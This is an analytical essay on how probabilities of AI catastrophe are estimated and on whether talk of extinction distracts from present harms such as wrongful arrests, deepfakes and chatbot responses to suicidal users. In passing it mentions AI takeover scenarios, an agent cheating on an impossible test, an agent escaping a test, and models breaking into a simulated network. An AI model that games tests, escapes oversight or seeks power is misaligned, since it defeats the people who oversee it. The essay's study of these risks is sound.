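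To combine the first two figures into one, we would need to know how likely rapid progress is. In 2025 the institute mistakenly reported that its average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. It had asked panellists what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that the rapid scenario was the best match. The institute corrected its report after a reader objected, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel.

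Another panel used a broader idea of catastrophe and gave higher estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) describes three rounds of anonymous questions in late 2025, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, including familiar present harms. They put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 above 10% for 18 of the risks, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. The gap between these estimates and the tournament's 3% doesn't show that experts have become more alarmed since 2022, because the two groups answered very different questions.

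### What happens to one person's estimate

The most famous figures come from individuals, and they change as people repeat them. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's post about AI killing all humans: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk criticises the figure for having no data behind it, but restates it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, gives 10% instead of more than 10% and adds the condition that proper safeguards are missing. Readers could have seen three different forecasts under Hubinger's name within eight days.

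Paul Christiano has given several estimates, which measure different things. In 2023 he gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance of the broader outcome that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future by then. In November 2026 he told Patel that an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) paraphrases him in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* as seeing a 50% chance of disaster in that case.

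These figures don't contradict one another, because they cover different outcomes and different periods. People could lose the future without dying, and some of the figures cover one year while others cover ten. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, adds that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, and that hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems in about a month had helped to change his view. Those results are a good reason to expect capable AI sooner, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it would turn against people.

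Christiano's figures also show that the risk depends on what people decide to do. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point on their website when they criticize "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the chance of disaster. One person might give a high number because they think disaster is nearly impossible to prevent, and another because they think people could prevent it but won't. If the public mistakes the second view for the first, it may give up on a problem it could have solved.

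A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay took this further by comparing AI with an asteroid. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid by asking what would happen if nobody did anything about it. With AI, it isn't clear what "doing nothing" would mean, because people build it, and companies try to make their products controllable for ordinary commercial reasons. Forecasters can still estimate the danger, but they should say which precautions they assume, and few do.

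### How the checkable forecasts have fared

Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of milestones, such as test results or economic effects, because people can soon find out who was right. The 2022 tournament asked about many such milestones. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers.

Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. Across four AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%. Both groups had overestimated progress in green technology. For instance, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while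 the median expert had predicted $3.50.

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that if we trust either group on AI risk, it should be the superforecasters. The record doesn't favour the more worried participants either, because the institute found almost no correlation between a participant's accuracy on these questions and how much risk they saw in the long run.

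Individuals also failed to beat two simple rules, one of which was to assume that nothing would change. That rule does very well on most questions, but it would never predict human extinction.

Later forecasts have also lagged behind progress in AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematics problems had been solved at the time. A year later, Levent Alpöge and Claude solved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with the proof that Lean's community certified. An expert who had spread the 60% evenly over fifteen years would have given about a 4% chance of a solution in the first year.

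Superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

If forecasters underestimated how fast AI would improve, those who gave a low probability of catastrophe because capable AI seemed far away may have underestimated the danger too. This doesn't apply to forecasters who expected capable AI but thought people would keep control of it, since none of the 38 answers is evidence about control.

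### Multiplying Carlsmith's premises

Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 argument shows where one such number comes from. He gave each of his six claims a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the probabilities. The first column below has his figures. The other two have invented figures for a sceptic and a worrier who both take the argument seriously.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Sceptic | Worrier |
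|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, planning AI is possible by 2070 | 65% | 50% | 90% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 60% | 95% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Some systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 30% | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| All six | 5.1% | 0.08% | 47% |

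The sceptic's and the worrier's totals differ by a factor of nearly 600, although neither has called any step impossible or certain. Raising each of Carlsmith's first five figures by ten percentage points would bring his total to 12%, and lowering each by ten would bring it to 1.8%. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim like the fourth is 55% or 75%, so a total of "about 5%" can't be precise.

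The table also shows which disagreements are worth arguing about. Events since 2021 have made the first claim look more likely, but raising its probability from 65% to 95% brings Carlsmith's total to only 7.5%. The sceptic and the worrier differ far more over how hard it is to build safe systems and over whether people could stop a disaster from growing.

Splitting an argument into steps can also mislead. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each one, and arrived at about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. As titotal explains, Silver probably treated the stages as too independent, because whatever got Trump through the early stages was also likely to help him in the later ones.

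The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose there is a 50% chance that advanced AI is inherently hard to control. If it is, each of three steps towards disaster has an 80% chance, and if it isn't, each has only a 10% chance. Each step then has an average chance of 45%, and multiplying the three gives 9%. The correct answer is

0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ ≈ 26%

because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. Carlsmith avoids this mistake in principle by assuming at each step that the earlier ones have happened, but it takes some effort to really imagine that. Someone who gives the fifth claim 40% may still be picturing a world in which AI has turned out to be fairly easy to control.

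Dependence between the claims can also make the product too high. Enormous damage from AI, as in the fourth claim, might frighten governments into much stronger controls, which would make the fifth claim less likely. A forecaster who overlooked that reaction would overestimate the danger, as would one who left out a necessary step because the story sounded convincing without it.

Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes by 2070 from AI systems that seek power in unintended ways. It leaves out terrorists with engineered viruses, wars started by automated weapons, and a gradual loss of control in which no system seizes power. If three such routes each had an independent 2% chance, the total would rise from 5% to nearly 11%. Refuting one scenario doesn't refute the others, but anyone who adds scenarios to the total should check that each is separate and existential.

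### Who gets asked

Narayanan and Kapoor think the published estimates are probably too high, partly because of who makes them. People often become AI researchers because they believe the technology will change the world, and colleagues reinforce that belief. In the smaller community that works on AI safety, giving a high probability of catastrophe can be a sign of commitment. The forecasting community also overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long taken AI risk seriously. Forecasters normally correct their biases when events prove them wrong, but almost no events can test their estimates of existential risk from AI.

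The probabilities listed on Yudkowsky and Soares's website come from an obviously selected group, since everyone on the list had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The list includes Geoffrey Hinton at more than 50% and Dan Hendrycks at more than 80%, up from about 20% two years before. It is good evidence that some distinguished scientists are very worried, but not of what scientists in general think.

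Selection can also bias estimates downward. Someone who was sure that AI would kill everyone might refuse to work on it, and so would not appear in a survey of AI researchers. Those who stay have careers, and often shares, that depend on the technology, which gives them a reason not to believe it is dangerous. titotal mentions normalcy bias, the habit of expecting the future to resemble the present, which makes people ignore warnings of natural disasters. Films about killer robots may instead lead people to overestimate the danger.

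Nobody knows how these biases balance out. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave aside the reasons for underestimation, because they think people who use high estimates to justify restricting others' freedom should bear the burden of proof. That is a reasonable rule for a political argument, but we can't use it to determine whether 3% is too high.

They seem mistaken in arguing that scoring rules encourage unsure forecasters to exaggerate by choosing a number from the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance of disaster is equally likely to be 10%, 0.1% or 0.001%. Scoring rules reward her for giving the average, about 3.4%, although her middle estimate is only 0.1%. The average is the correct probability given her uncertainty. If three bags held those shares of black balls and she drew a ball from one of the bags at random, her chance of drawing a black one would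 also be about 3.4%.

### What is a guess good for?

People who defend the estimates mostly accept that they are subjective, but argue that vague words are worse. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story to show that numbers mean very different things to different people. But if Khan had only called herself an optimist, nobody would have learned that her optimism included a 15% chance of doom. Narayanan and Kapoor also use a number to disagree with her, saying that 15% is about a thousand times more than they would call techno-optimist, which would put the limit near 0.015%.

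A number also gives critics a specific claim to dispute. Christiano estimates a 10% risk of takeover within a year and a chance of about one in three that superintelligence will arrive in that time if nobody slows down. If only a superintelligence could take over so soon, these figures imply about a 30% chance that it would do so once it existed. A critic can dispute either the chance that superintelligence arrives or the chance that it then takes over. By November 2027 everyone will know whether it arrived, but its failure to arrive would be only weak evidence against Christiano, who gave that outcome a two-in-three chance.

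Probabilities can also help people follow an unusual event as it develops. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34%. They raised it to 45% by late January and 70% on 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing predictions of no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. Wars have happened many times before, though, so this shows that probabilities can be useful for rare political events, not that anyone can reliably estimate the chance of extinction.

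Refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the problem either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers asked how they could be confident of this if the risk is so uncertain. To compare the risk with and without restrictions, they need some idea of how large it is in each case, even if they never write it down. The comparison needs less precision than an estimate of the total risk, but it still relies on judgement about events that have never happened, as Hubinger's figure does.

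A lack of good evidence also doesn't make a low figure the safe choice, just as someone who knows nothing about a new chemical can't conclude that it is harmless. But ignorance doesn't justify a high figure either. In titotal's example, Ed knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have an enormous eruption in the next 50 years, so he says the chance is 5%. That is 700 times the scientific estimate of about 1 in 14,000.

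Ed could have looked up the answer, which nobody can do for AI. But we can at least use Carlsmith's premises to work out how much confidence the extreme figures require. Someone who gives the first two claims 90% each, which seems fair after the progress of the past year, can only end up at one in a million by giving the other four about 3% each, or by being almost certain that at least one of them is false. Someone who ends up above 90% must give the six claims more than 98% each on average. It is hard to see what evidence about machines that nobody has built could justify either. An estimate of 0.1% or 40% requires much less certainty, but we can't yet tell from any measurement which of those two is closer.

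## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, talk of AI catastrophe takes attention and resources from present harms. Most people who make this argument also think catastrophe is very unlikely, but someone who puts the chance of extinction at 40% can also think that people talk about it too much. Because the argument is about the effects of talking, researchers can test at least part of it without knowing how likely extinction is.

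### What the critics object to

In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks, published an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful AI systems for at least six months. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied within days, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing. They cited companies that built products from artists' work without paying for it, workers who developed post-traumatic stress while filtering the products' output, and immigrants who faced "digital border walls". They wanted companies to disclose what they train their systems on and to answer for what the systems produce. They also wanted the people most affected to have a say, instead of leaving the subject to executives and industry-funded academics.

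They also objected to the letter's phrase "powerful digital minds", because they thought such language makes a machine sound responsible for things that a company chose to do. If software wrongly refuses a patient treatment, for example, somebody sold it and somebody else decided to rely on it, and both would probably rather discuss whether machines might go rogue than their own decisions.

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who directs research at Gebru's institute, made a similar case in the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They urged regulators to look at wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers out of wages. They also compared chatbots to "enormous Magic 8 Balls", which is hard to defend now that AI systems can prove difficult theorems. But this hardly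 weakens the rest of their case, since a wrongful arrest does the same harm whether or not AI can do mathematics.

Melanie Mitchell told El País in 2024 that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now". *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages investment, weakens the case for regulation, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, told the journal that industry leaders' letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

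After the alarm of September 2026, Ball took up this last charge in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He thinks the public has let the industry set the terms of debate, and that critics should challenge those terms instead of arguing about probabilities.

### Three present harms

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at home, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing watches. Facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence photo to an image from a shop's security camera, and he spent about 30 hours in custody. By early 2025, The Washington Post had found at least eight Americans whom police had wrongly arrested after such a match. The true number could be higher, because police often don't tell suspects that they used the software.

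Deepfake pornography affects far more people. In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on how the group defined "sexualised", but even a tenth as many images would mean a great many victims.

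The third harm is to people in distress. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged him, and the company denies that it caused his death. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure shows how many lives could depend on whether a chatbot responds well, but it isn't a count of people whom ChatGPT harmed. Any service of that size has many suicidal users, and the chatbot may have helped some of them.

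None of these harms requires a superintelligence. Branko Marcetic, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), adds that exaggerating AI's abilities can itself cause harm, because it encourages people to use AI in war or medicine before it is ready and to trust its answers when they are wrong. If he is right, talk of all-powerful machines could hurt people even without distracting from present harms.

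### What the argument has to show

Swoboda and colleagues reduce the distraction argument to two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
- It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

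The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from dealing with present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it is happening, whether talk of existential risk is the cause, and whether the effect takes anything away from work on present harms. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they aren't neutral, but their three questions are fair.

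*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, gives the best account of how the distraction would work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and people tend to focus on whatever others are focusing on. If extinction becomes a global priority, some other problem must get less attention. Richards and colleagues want research on extinction risk to continue, but at a lower priority than present risks.

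This is true, but it doesn't show what will get less attention. A new worry about AI could displace another worry about AI or a story about football. It could even make people curious about AI in general, so that they also read about biased algorithms. The argument therefore needs evidence of displacement, and the evidence on public concern may differ from the evidence on press coverage, laws, money or company power.

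### Do warnings make people care less?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on public concern, run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others read headlines about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that only the content would differ.

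Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. They did not make people think it was less capable of causing immediate harm, and in the first experiment that rating also rose, by 0.18 points. People still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

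One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, of which about three would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none of the effects were real. After they corrected for this, the drop fell just short of statistical significance. In the third experiment, the rating rose by an estimated 0.11 points. The published p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the earlier one looks unlikely, though a small one remains possible.

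*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Participants didn't have to choose between the two kinds of harm and could rate both nine out of ten, but a minister can't spend the same afternoon on both. Participants also read only a few headlines, once, and even the control group had lived through the warnings of 2023. Most importantly, they were members of the public, while the critics are at least as worried about legislators, funders and editors. Hoes herself concluded more cautiously, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

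Being concerned about a risk is also different from acting on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on which messages would make them most likely to do something about AI, such as sign a petition. The survey used 18 messages on six themes, and each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of the six themes.

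If extinction is such a weak message, it is unlikely to have pushed present harms out of the public's mind. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through all the famous warnings, while searches for "AI regulation" rose only in August 2025, with the news about chatbots and suicide. However, they tested three messages per theme and asked people which ones they found compelling, without observing what anyone did. They also ran the survey eleven months before Jacob Coxon's post reached 100 million people, and a warning from an insider who has just resigned may work much better than a slogan in a survey.

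### Headlines, laws and grants

A topic's share of press coverage can fall while the number of stories about it grows. Suppose newspapers publish 100 stories about AI in a month, 5 of them about extinction, and a year later they publish 400, 100 of them about extinction. The share about everything else has fallen from 95% to 75%, which a critic could call distraction, but the number of those stories has more than tripled, from 95 to 300. Swoboda and colleagues report that searches about AI ethics grew or held steady after the warnings of 2023. Searches are only an indirect guide to what newspapers print, though, and interest in AI ethics might have grown faster without competition from warnings about extinction.

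The record on laws is easier to check. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 when alarm about extinction was at its height, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. In autumn 2025 he signed a law requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed one requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts. In May 2025 Congress, which has passed very little on AI, made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes without the consent of the people shown.

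These examples are strong evidence against the claim that politicians only write laws about hypothetical AI. They don't show what politicians would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction, or whether the laws are enforced.

The critics have better evidence from Britain. At its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions about risk concerned existential dangers or subjects close to them, and the other covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. Swoboda and colleagues answer that an international summit naturally focuses on global problems, much as climate summits discuss warming more than litter. But in February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute would still work on some present harms, such as fraud and sexual images of children,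 but it had narrowed its work to serious dangers and dropped one of the critics' main concerns, as they had predicted.

Two policies can also conflict even when both get plenty of attention, and a government then has to choose between them. Richards and colleagues point out that limiting the open release of AI models might make it harder for a rogue system to spread, but could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

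The critics' own organisations seem to have done well at winning grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the big warnings, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Its support for Gebru's institute rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Two organisations are a tiny sample, and Ford may have begun making its decisions before the warnings, but these grants don't suggest a shortage of funding.

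Marcus thinks people worried about extinction have raised perhaps a billion dollars of their own. Whether that money was diverted from work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have done with it. Someone who gives because she fears human extinction might otherwise have funded work on pandemics or nuclear weapons rather than on biased hiring software.

### Does alarm make the companies richer?

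Marcus writes that every time people shout that AI will kill us all, venture capitalists "toss in billions more". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that the biggest single consequence of the whole campaign of warnings has been to make the companies more powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise argues that such warnings advertise the technology's extraordinary power.

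Investment in AI and alarm about it rose together. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues suggest, more simply, that ChatGPT's success both attracted investors and frightened people. The timing fits this explanation better, since Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter and four months before the one-sentence statement on extinction.

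Companies that reject the warnings have also attracted plenty of money, so investors evidently don't need to hear about extinction to fund AI. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on AI while Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, was calling the fears overblown. Nvidia became the world's most valuable company under Jensen Huang, who has complained about talk of doom.

Marcus has better evidence for his claim about how the companies began. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long supported work on existential risk, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. So fear of AI did help create companies that now build it, at a time when few other people took the idea of human-level AI seriously. But this doesn't show that fear accounts for the far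 larger sums the companies received once they had products to sell.

Researchers could test the claim about recent investment by comparing how companies' valuations change after a prominent warning and after a successful new model, but both now appear so often that their effects would be hard to separate. In a cleaner experiment, researchers could show professional investors the same company's plans, with or without a warning from its founder that the product might end the world, and ask how much they would invest. Marcus provides no evidence of either kind.

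Nature also charged that alarm weakens the case for regulation. If it did, the industry's allies should welcome it, but many don't. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed public hostility on a billion-dollar "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trippenbach and colleagues mention new political funds set up to elect opponents of AI regulation, which would have little purpose if warnings of extinction were already preventing regulation. *Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech* calls it unusual for the heads of leading companies to say that their product might end the world. Tobacco and oil companies certainly played down the dangers of their products.

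In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would burden its smaller competitors. His charge is nearly the reverse of Nature's, since it assumes that alarm produces regulation. It is also more plausible in some cases. A requirement to test every model for dangerous abilities would cost a start-up about as much as a large company, which could more easily afford it. But proposed rules differ in who would have to pay, so the charge has to be checked against each one. California's law on catastrophic risk, for instance, puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers.

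### Can present harms crowd out preparation?

If attention is limited, concern about present harms could also distract from catastrophic risks. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, compares Nature's editorial to the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in cold weather. A NASA manager asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. An immediate, definite launch date easily draws more attention than a warning about something that might happen. Price doesn't claim to know that AI is as dangerous as its critics fear, but he objects that a leading scientific journal dismissed the possibility without the expertise to do so.

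Preparation also has to start early. The UK AI Security Institute and its partner needed five months to build the simulated network that OpenAI's models broke into. If the institute's staff had spent those months on complaints about chatbots, the public would have learned about the models' abilities later, perhaps when criminals used them.

Policymakers gave existential risk less attention at the 2025 AI summit in Paris than at the two previous summits, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. But their attention didn't mainly shift to present harms. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order, which included measures against both bias and dangerous models. In this case, both groups of critics had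 more to fear from people who wanted AI to grow as fast as possible than from each other.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who are themselves worried about extinction, want to use public concern about jobs and children to create demand for broader regulation. This might work, but voters with those concerns will presumably get laws that address only them. An age limit for chatbots, for example, could protect some teenagers but would do nothing about an AI agent that escapes from a test.

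Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present and future dangers have common causes, so people can tackle them together. This argument is more convincing for some harms than for others. A chatbot that learns to please a suicidal teenager and an agent that learns to cheat on an impossible test both show what can happen when developers reward the wrong thing. But Robert Williams was arrested because detectives relied on a poor facial recognition match, and no research on superintelligence would have helped him. Detroit has since barred its police from making arrests on facial recognition alone. Still, a regulator with the power to inspect companies' internal records could both find out how chatbots treat people in distress and read the evidence that Anthropic redacted about how fast its models are improving.

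## How should a speculative catastrophe be weighed against present harm?

When Jacob Tsimerman gave up mathematical research for AI safety, he wanted other mathematicians to help, although he thought an international treaty would probably achieve far more than they could. Gowers explains the reasoning by calculating that if mathematicians could cut the probability of human extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, since more than eight billion people are alive today.

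To find the expected value of an action, we multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The eight million is an average, not a forecast. In 999 cases out of 1,000 the mathematicians' work would make no difference, and in the remaining case it would save everyone.

The calculation works only if 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points. A reduction of that size would remove a hundredth of a 10% risk but all of a 0.1% risk, which would be much harder. The figure of eight million lives therefore depends on guesses about how large the danger is and how much of it mathematicians can remove.

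### What a billion dollars could do

We also need to know what else the same effort could achieve. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) uses as a benchmark a 2021 estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that $5,000 spent on bed nets could save a life from malaria. If that price held for much larger sums, a billion dollars would save 200,000 lives.

Suppose a donor could spend the billion on AI safety instead. Let p be the probability that AI will kill all eight billion people, and r the share of that risk the money would remove. The expected number of lives saved is

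8,000,000,000 × p × r

If the money removes a thousandth of the risk, the two options are equally good when p is 2.5%. A donor should choose AI safety if they think the risk is higher than that, and bed nets if they think it is lower. But if the money removes only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, it would save just 80,000 lives even if extinction were otherwise certain, so bed nets would be the better choice at any value of p.

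The guess about how much a project would reduce the risk matters as much as the guess about how large the risk is, but people argue far more about the second. Nobody has measured how much existential risk a billion dollars removes, and the spending could even add to it. For example, fear of AI helped to create some of the companies that now build it. If a project has a 60% chance of removing a thousandth of the risk and a 40% chance of adding a thousandth, it removes only a five-thousandth on average, and the break-even risk rises to 12.5%.

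Bed nets are a high standard of comparison, and they don't address harms from AI. A closer comparison is a hypothetical billion dollars spent on better help for suicidal chatbot users that would save 2,000 lives. The break-even risk would be only 0.025% if the safety money removed a thousandth of the risk, and 2.5% if it removed a hundred-thousandth.

Many present harms don't fit this calculation. A wrongful arrest or a fake sexual image usually kills nobody, so someone would have to decide how many of them are as bad as a death. Reducing present harms also doesn't always compete with preventing catastrophe for money. Detroit changed a rule to stop its police from making arrests based on facial recognition alone, which takes far less than a billion dollars. The formula also leaves out a takeover that disempowers everyone but kills nobody. Someone who thinks that would be half as bad as extinction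 could add half its probability to p.

### What would a government pay?

Governments often approve safety measures that cost far more than $5,000 for each life they save. American agencies value a life at about $10 million. Economists estimate this figure from how much people will pay to slightly reduce their risk of death, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher one. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies this value to AI. The value implies that a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of dying, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones points out that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output in response to Covid, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

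In Jones's baseline case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's national output would remove half of the removable part. Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year until then, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. In ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of them because the danger was tiny or spending did too little. It was also zero when Jones lowered the baseline risk to 0.1%. These calculations leave out future generations. According to Gilson (2026), Jones's modelling suggests spending at least 1% of American output, or more than $310 billion a year.

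The baseline answer conflicts with the value of life that Jones assumes. If a person would pay $100,000 to remove a 1% risk, she should pay about $33,000 to remove a third of it. But output per person is $86,000 a year, and spending 15.8% of that for ten years comes to about $136,000. The model appears to count ten years of benefits from the spending but only one year of its cost. If we count all ten years of cost, the best amount to spend in the baseline case is zero, and spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above roughly 2 or 3%. The simulations use the same model, so their average is probably much too high as well.

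A simpler calculation still supports spending large sums in some cases. Spending 1% of output for ten years would cost each American about $8,600, which is worthwhile if it cuts their risk of death by at least 0.086 percentage points. The table shows how much of the danger that spending would have to remove to be worthwhile, and how much a billion dollars would have to remove to be as cost-effective as bed nets.

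| | Risk of 10% | Risk of 1% | Risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths worldwide | 800 million | 80 million | 8,000 |
| Share of the risk $1 billion must remove to match bed nets | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 400 | Impossible |
| Share 1% of US output for ten years must remove to repay Americans | 1 in 116 | 1 in 12 | Impossible |

Spending on AI safety can be worthwhile by a government's standards but not by a donor's. Jones's baseline implies that the first billion dollars would remove only about one part in 90,000 of the risk. If the risk were 10%, that would save about 370 American lives in expectation, at $2.7 million each. This is a good price by the standards of American road safety, but the same money would save far more people if spent on bed nets.

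In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over a decade. They think these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Even using a low value for a life and heavily discounting future benefits, they put the gain at $646 billion.

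The 0.1-point cut is a judgement, like Jones's figures for what spending can achieve. But AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost, and at the same valuation that spending would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Most of the money would go on preparing for pandemics, and Shulman and Thornley argue that this would be worthwhile even if it only made another pandemic like Covid less likely.

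### Small chances and enormous stakes

If the stakes are large enough, expected value can seem to justify almost anything. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines a mugger who has forgotten his gun but asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet anyway. The mugger says he has magic powers and will use them to reward Pascal the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. The expected gain is 100 happy days, while the money in the wallet is worth only one, so Pascal hands over the wallet.

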